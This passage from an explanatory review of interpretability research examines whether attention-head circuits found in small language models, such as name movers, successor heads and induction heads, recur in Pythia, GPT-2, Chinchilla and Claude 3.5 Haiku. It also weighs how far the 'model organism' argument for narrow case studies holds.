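- The circuit takes up a similar share of the model.
- The same methods of analysis still work.

Any of these can be true without the others. A large model could have name movers but choose between two names in a different way, and a method that scales well might reveal an unfamiliar mechanism.

### The same kinds of head

Researchers have found heads that pass the behavioural test for induction in models with up to 20 billion parameters. For successor heads, which promote "Tuesday" after "Monday", there is also evidence from the weights. The test in *Successor Heads* works like the copying test for name movers, except that a head passes for "Monday" if attending to that token would raise "Tuesday" more than any other day. A head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens in eight sequences, including numbers,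 months and letters. Such heads appear in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

These heads also seem to read similar information in different models. In Pythia-1.4B, a sparse autoencoder produced ten features that roughly encode the last digit of a number. The feature for 2 is active on "2", "32" and "172", and also on "February", "second" and "twelve". Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head promote "eighth", as expected if the head uses these features. When the new digit was larger than the old one, such exchanges worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53 per cent for months. They failed for days and letters.

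Exchanges to a smaller digit worked much less well, because the head favours numbers above the correct successor over numbers below it. The ten features do not have this bias, so it must come from other information the head uses. GPT-2 small similarly tends to predict a later year even when an earlier one would be correct, but this resemblance alone does not show that successor heads cause the mistakes with years.

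Name movers have a narrower function, but they also recur. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed several kinds of head through the training of Pythia models, each of which has 154 published checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens. They studied four tasks, including the name and year-span tasks. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they used a fast gradient-based method to search each checkpoint for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

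In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned the name task. Larger models did not always learn it sooner. Those with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion took about as long as the one with 160 million. The timing fits, but does not prove, the suggestion by Tigges and colleagues that the time these heads take to form limits how fast even a large model can learn the task.

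Individual heads did not keep their roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the main successor head, 5.9, lost that behaviour as head 11.0 gained it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout. Self-repair may help to explain this, but Tigges and colleagues did not test whether it does. A list of heads such as "9.6, 9.9 and 10.0" therefore describes one model at one point in its training, even if every model of that type has name movers.

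Two heads of the same kind can also have opposite effects on the answer. In GPT-2 small, the negative heads suppress the right name. In the larger GPT-2 medium, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found one negative head, 19.1, that attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of the wrong name. It contributes more to the right answer than any other head. The heads that determine where it attends are mostly different from those that determine where the name movers attend, which may be why it can pick out a different name than they do.

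Tigges and colleagues likewise found that copy-suppression heads help on the name task in Pythia. Earlier parts of the model already predict both names strongly, and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often. Later self-repair experiments by Gupta and colleagues complicate this finding, because the suppression heads they selected in the 410-million-parameter Pythia worked against the correct name. Knowing that a head suppresses predicted tokens is evidently not enough to tell whether it will help.

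### The same algorithm

To find out whether the algorithm survives when heads change roles, Tigges and colleagues divided the name circuit into three steps: heads that write to the output, heads that steer the name movers, and heads that inform the steering heads about the repeated name. For each step they calculated

share explained = effect of the heads of the expected kinds / effect of all heads that could influence this step

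Name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70 per cent of the direct effect on the output. The shares for the other two steps were generally above 50 per cent. All three shares stayed fairly level through training in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, even when individual heads swapped roles.

The steering heads in these models also use the position signal that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. When Tigges and colleagues removed information about position but kept information about which name repeats, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to "John".

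This is good evidence that the broad outline stays the same, but the criteria leave room for differences. A head that wrote to the output needed a score of only 10 per cent on the test for its class. Heads in the earliest step needed only above-average scores for induction or for attending to duplicate tokens, followed by an inspection of their attention patterns. A share just above 50 per cent also means that heads of unknown kinds account for nearly half of a step. These measures would probably detect a replacement of the model's whole algorithm, but they could miss a second method operating beside the first.

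One difference did show up. Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, although the larger Pythia models do. This need not change the later steps, because induction heads can also supply the information that "John" repeats. The versions of the circuit compare as follows:

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers copy "Mary" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other heads steer them away from "John" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
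| Duplicate-token heads take part | Yes | Yes | No |
| Name that negative heads suppress | "Mary" | "John" | "John" |

Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium. They noticed that some heads that write to the output attend to neither name, and suspected that the larger model does something more complicated. Merullo and colleagues traced the circuit more fully and found all the main classes of head from the original circuit.

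They then looked for the same circuit in a task about colours. The prompt lists three objects, say a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. A solved example comes first, to show the model what kind of answer to give. GPT-2 medium handles the question about the pencil in three steps:

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has appeared before.
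2. "Content gatherer" heads carry information about the pencil from the question to the end of the prompt.
3. Mover heads use this information to attend to a colour in the list and copy it.

When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, about what guessing among the three colours would give. Blocking the same attention in random heads from those layers left accuracy unchanged at 49.9 per cent.

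Of the 32 heads in either the name circuit or the colour circuit, 25 (78 per cent) were in both. Three S-inhibition heads and the negative head were only in the name circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the colour circuit. The model mostly uses the same heads to find a repeated word and to copy the answer, but it steers the mover heads' attention away from certain words in the name task and towards certain words in the colour task.

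This suggested a reason for the model's poor accuracy on colours, only 49.6 per cent. It always answered with one of the three listed colours, so its problem was choosing between them. The S-inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of singling out the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads, and the negative head, to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours:

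| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head | 78.1% |
| Three S-inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The experiment is not a practical repair, because choosing the wrong colours requires knowing the right answer. Pointing the negative head at two wrong answers also lowers their scores, as expected. The result for the S-inhibition heads is more informative, because they act mainly through the movers. After the intervention, the movers paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right one. The connection between the two types of head therefore works on this task, although the model does not use it well.

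Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because its solution looked similar to the name task's, so the 78 per cent overlap is not a reliable guide to other pairs of tasks. In the same model, only 3 of the 18 parts in the year-span circuit also belonged to the name circuit.

The overlap in heads also shrank with model size. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the ten heads from GPT-2 XL's name circuit behaved the same way on the colour task, four as movers and one as a negative head, although they were not among the ten most important heads there. Larger models may have more heads available for each job. Merullo and colleagues examined only the last step of the algorithm in these two models, so their results do not show whether the whole algorithm is the same.

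In GPT-2 medium, as in GPT-2 small, attention heads and MLP layers handle different parts of the year-span task. The attention heads, several of them induction heads, bring the start year to the final position, and the MLP layers do most of the comparison. Neither Merullo and colleagues nor Tigges and colleagues examined whether the comparison again comes from a sum over many neurons, the more surprising part of the original finding.

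### The same share of the model

Larger models tend to have larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues counted the heads and MLP layers in each circuit, averaged the counts over training, and compared them with model size. The correlation was 0.72 for the name task and 0.9 for the year-span task, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line increase. They think more heads share each role in a larger model, rather than each head becoming more specialised.

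The correlation of 0.72 for names is weak evidence because Pythia has only six models in this range. With six points, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in ten. The correlation of 0.9 is much less likely to be due to chance.

Neither correlation shows whether the circuit's share of the model stays the same. Pythia-70M has 54 parts (48 heads and 6 MLP layers) and Pythia-2.8B has 1,056. A hypothetical circuit that grew from 20 parts in the smaller model to 200 in the larger one would fall from 37 to 19 per cent of the model. In some cases, the number of parts also varied a lot during training, even while the algorithm stayed the same.

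Shares are also hard to compare across studies because they depend on what is counted. The name circuit in GPT-2 small uses 26 heads, which is 18 per cent of the model's heads, but only 1.1 per cent of all combinations of a head and a position. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) selected 45 of 5,200 parts in Chinchilla, or 0.9 per cent, but these are only the parts near the end of the circuit, so the whole circuit must be larger. There is no good evidence that circuits occupy a constant share of a model, and the methods used so far could not easily establish it.

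### The same methods

Lieberum and colleagues wanted to know whether logit attribution, attention patterns and activation patching would still work on a model with 80 layers and 64 heads in each. They used multiple-choice questions with the options A to D, on six topics that Chinchilla handles well. Unlike the name and year tasks, this one is beyond smaller models of the same family:

| Model | Accuracy when choosing the letter | Accuracy when choosing the answer's text |
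|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Random guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions would score 25 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher when it could choose the text of an answer instead of its letter, so it had some of the relevant knowledge, but it could not match an answer to its letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied how the model finds the letter and left aside how it determines the answer.

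Thirty-two heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80 per cent of the positive direct contributions to the right letter's score. Inserting these 45 parts' outputs from one question while the model answered another was enough to make it give the first question's letter most of the time.

Among the 45 parts, they found "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it. In earlier layers, content gatherers such as head 24.18 attend to the text of the right answer and change the correct letter heads' queries. This is much like the arrangement that steers name movers, and Merullo and colleagues took the term "content gatherer" from this study. So the methods ran on a much larger model and revealed familiar kinds of parts.

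The information that passes between these parts was harder to identify. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could compress the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions without harming performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that these dimensions encode an item's place in a list, so that a query for "second item" would match the key at B. If so, the choice of labels should not matter.

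They checked this by replacing A to D with random capital letters. The compressed attention then produced only a third to a half of the expected improvement. When they used the numbers 1 to 4 instead, Chinchilla did the task badly, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads appear to combine a general signal for position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D. The explanation is partly right but would not reliably predict what the model does with unusual labels.

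Some effects also remained unexplained. The two parts with the largest direct effects had noticeably smaller total effects, and patching parts separately for each letter gave confusing results. Lieberum and colleagues suspected backup behaviour but did not test for it. They also marked several connections in their circuit diagram as unproven. Their study is stronger evidence that the methods can locate important parts in a large model than that the methods can explain those parts.

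### What attribution graphs found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's attribution graphs trace features instead of heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gets these features from a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. Replacing the MLP layers with these features gives a "replacement model". The best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident.

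To study one prompt, they add a correction for every error, so that the replacement's output matches the original exactly. They also fix the attention patterns and the scaling in the normalisation layers at the values from the original run. The influence of one feature on another then takes a simple form:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The influences on a feature add up to its total input, so researchers can trace the answer back to the prompt. Even after they remove the less important features and connections, a graph of these influences may contain hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Since a replacement model can give the right output for the wrong reasons, researchers also change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

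Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model in commercial use at the time. Their closest case to the year-span task is addition. Asked for 36 + 59, the model works along two routes at once:

- One route estimates the size of the answer. It combines features for "about 36" and "about 60" into a feature for a sum near 92.
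- The other finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5.

Neither route gives the answer alone, but together they favour 95. The years also involved combining partial results, but here each route determines a recognisable property of the answer.

The case also bears on whether GPT-2 small memorised its years or learned a general rule. The feature for 6 + 9 is like an entry in a memorised addition table, but it is used far beyond explicit sums. It is active, for example, when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year, 1995, is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded, and these numbers end in 6 and 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. A mechanism can therefore rely on a lookup table and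 still be quite general, as long as the model can detect when the table applies.

Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes on almost every prompt they investigated. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, but it also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the longer route affects the answer. Similarly, the docstring model can find an argument's name by following the definition or by counting lines.

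Lindsey and colleagues also found late-layer features that resemble the negative heads. These features are active just before a particular word, such as "Austin", and lower its score. Lindsey's team suspects that they regulate the model's confidence, which is also what Wang and colleagues guessed about the negative heads. Lindsey's team is unsure of the features' exact role and of why they are so common. Because these features replace MLP layers, they are closer to the erasure that McGrath and colleagues found in MLP layers than to copy suppression by an attention head.

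Larger models seem to share more features between languages. The same features were active on translations of a text more often in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. This is compatible with the results of Merullo and colleagues, who measured whether a model uses the same heads for different tasks. A larger model could easily share more features between languages while reusing fewer heads between tasks.

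Attribution graphs are poorly suited to confirming three of the four circuits. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, a graph includes what the heads copy (the OV circuits) but not why they attend where they do (the QK circuits). It could show that information about the name "Mary" reached the end of the sentence, but not how the repetition of "John" made the name movers attend to "Mary". It would also miss the matching step in an induction head and the step that finds the right argument in a docstring. Lindsey and colleagues had the same problem when they asked a model for the opposite of "small". An important part of how the model produced "large" seemed to involve changing where heads attend, which the graph could not show.

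Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they also chose their examples from the cases that had worked. Their results show that these mechanisms occur in a model people used, but not that the mechanisms are typical of it.

### Small models as model organisms

Wang and colleagues defended the study of one narrow task by comparing it to biology, where researchers learn about many species from detailed work on a few, such as fruit flies and mice. They expected a detailed study of one clearly defined task in one model to reveal phenomena that occur much more widely. This works only if narrow cases allow unusually deep explanations and the findings recur in other models and on other tasks.

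The analogy requires general phenomena to recur in larger models, but not every detail of the circuit. Biologists can learn about genes from fruit flies even though a fly's genes are not in the same places as a human's. On this reading, the changes in head numbers in Pythia and the missing duplicate-token heads are not serious objections. Several general phenomena do recur. The position signal reappears in Pythia, and Chinchilla's signal for an item's place in a list looks like another pointer. Researchers have also found self-repair and suppression in larger models, although their strength and their effect on the answer vary.

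The clearest advantage of the narrow case studies is their depth. Nobody has described a behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku one attention head at a time, as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-2 small. But the completeness tests showed that even the small circuits have gaps, and if researchers have misunderstood a phenomenon in a small model, finding it again in a large one will not make it clearer.

The evidence that the findings recur in other models relies heavily on a few model families. The Pythia models all have a similar architecture and were trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often the training data require them, which would explain why the heads appeared at similar times at every size. If that is right, models trained on other data might develop the heads at different times or in a different order. The GPT-2 results and the successor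 heads in Llama-2 make it unlikely that all the findings are specific to Pythia, but nobody has repeated the full comparison across training in a second family.

Common ancestry gives biologists an independent reason to expect similarities between species. Separately trained language models have no common ancestor, and are alike because they have similar architectures, the same training objective and overlapping training text from the web. That may be reason enough to expect them to learn the same solutions, but it is a weaker guarantee and depends on developers continuing to build models in similar ways.

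The choice of easy tasks is a bigger problem. Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that small models can do, and all but the weakest of their models did them about equally well. Larger models may not have needed to learn anything different. The researchers warn that harder tasks allow more solutions and may not show the same consistency. The multiple-choice study is encouraging because it found similar parts on a task that a 7-billion-parameter model could not do. It is one case, though, and the explanation held only partly when the labels changed.

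Some phenomena may not appear in narrow tasks. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" are often active at the line break, before it starts the second line. Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for other words at that point in 25 poems, and the model ended the second line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. The four case studies were unlikely to reveal this kind of planning because they covered how a model chooses the next name, number or token. The model-organism argument therefore gives more reason to expect that findings from small models will recur in larger ones than to think that researchers have found most of what matters.

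The docstring circuit has the least support from this work. Tigges et al., Merullo et al. and Lieberum et al. all studied other tasks. Successor heads show that a larger model can have heads with several functions, and the graphs from Claude 3.5 Haiku show parallel routes. Neither result shows that a larger model matches each argument with the one before it, as the four-layer model does. A larger model that completes docstrings perfectly might just count the lines. The prompts with extra arguments would be a good first test because they distinguish between the two methods.
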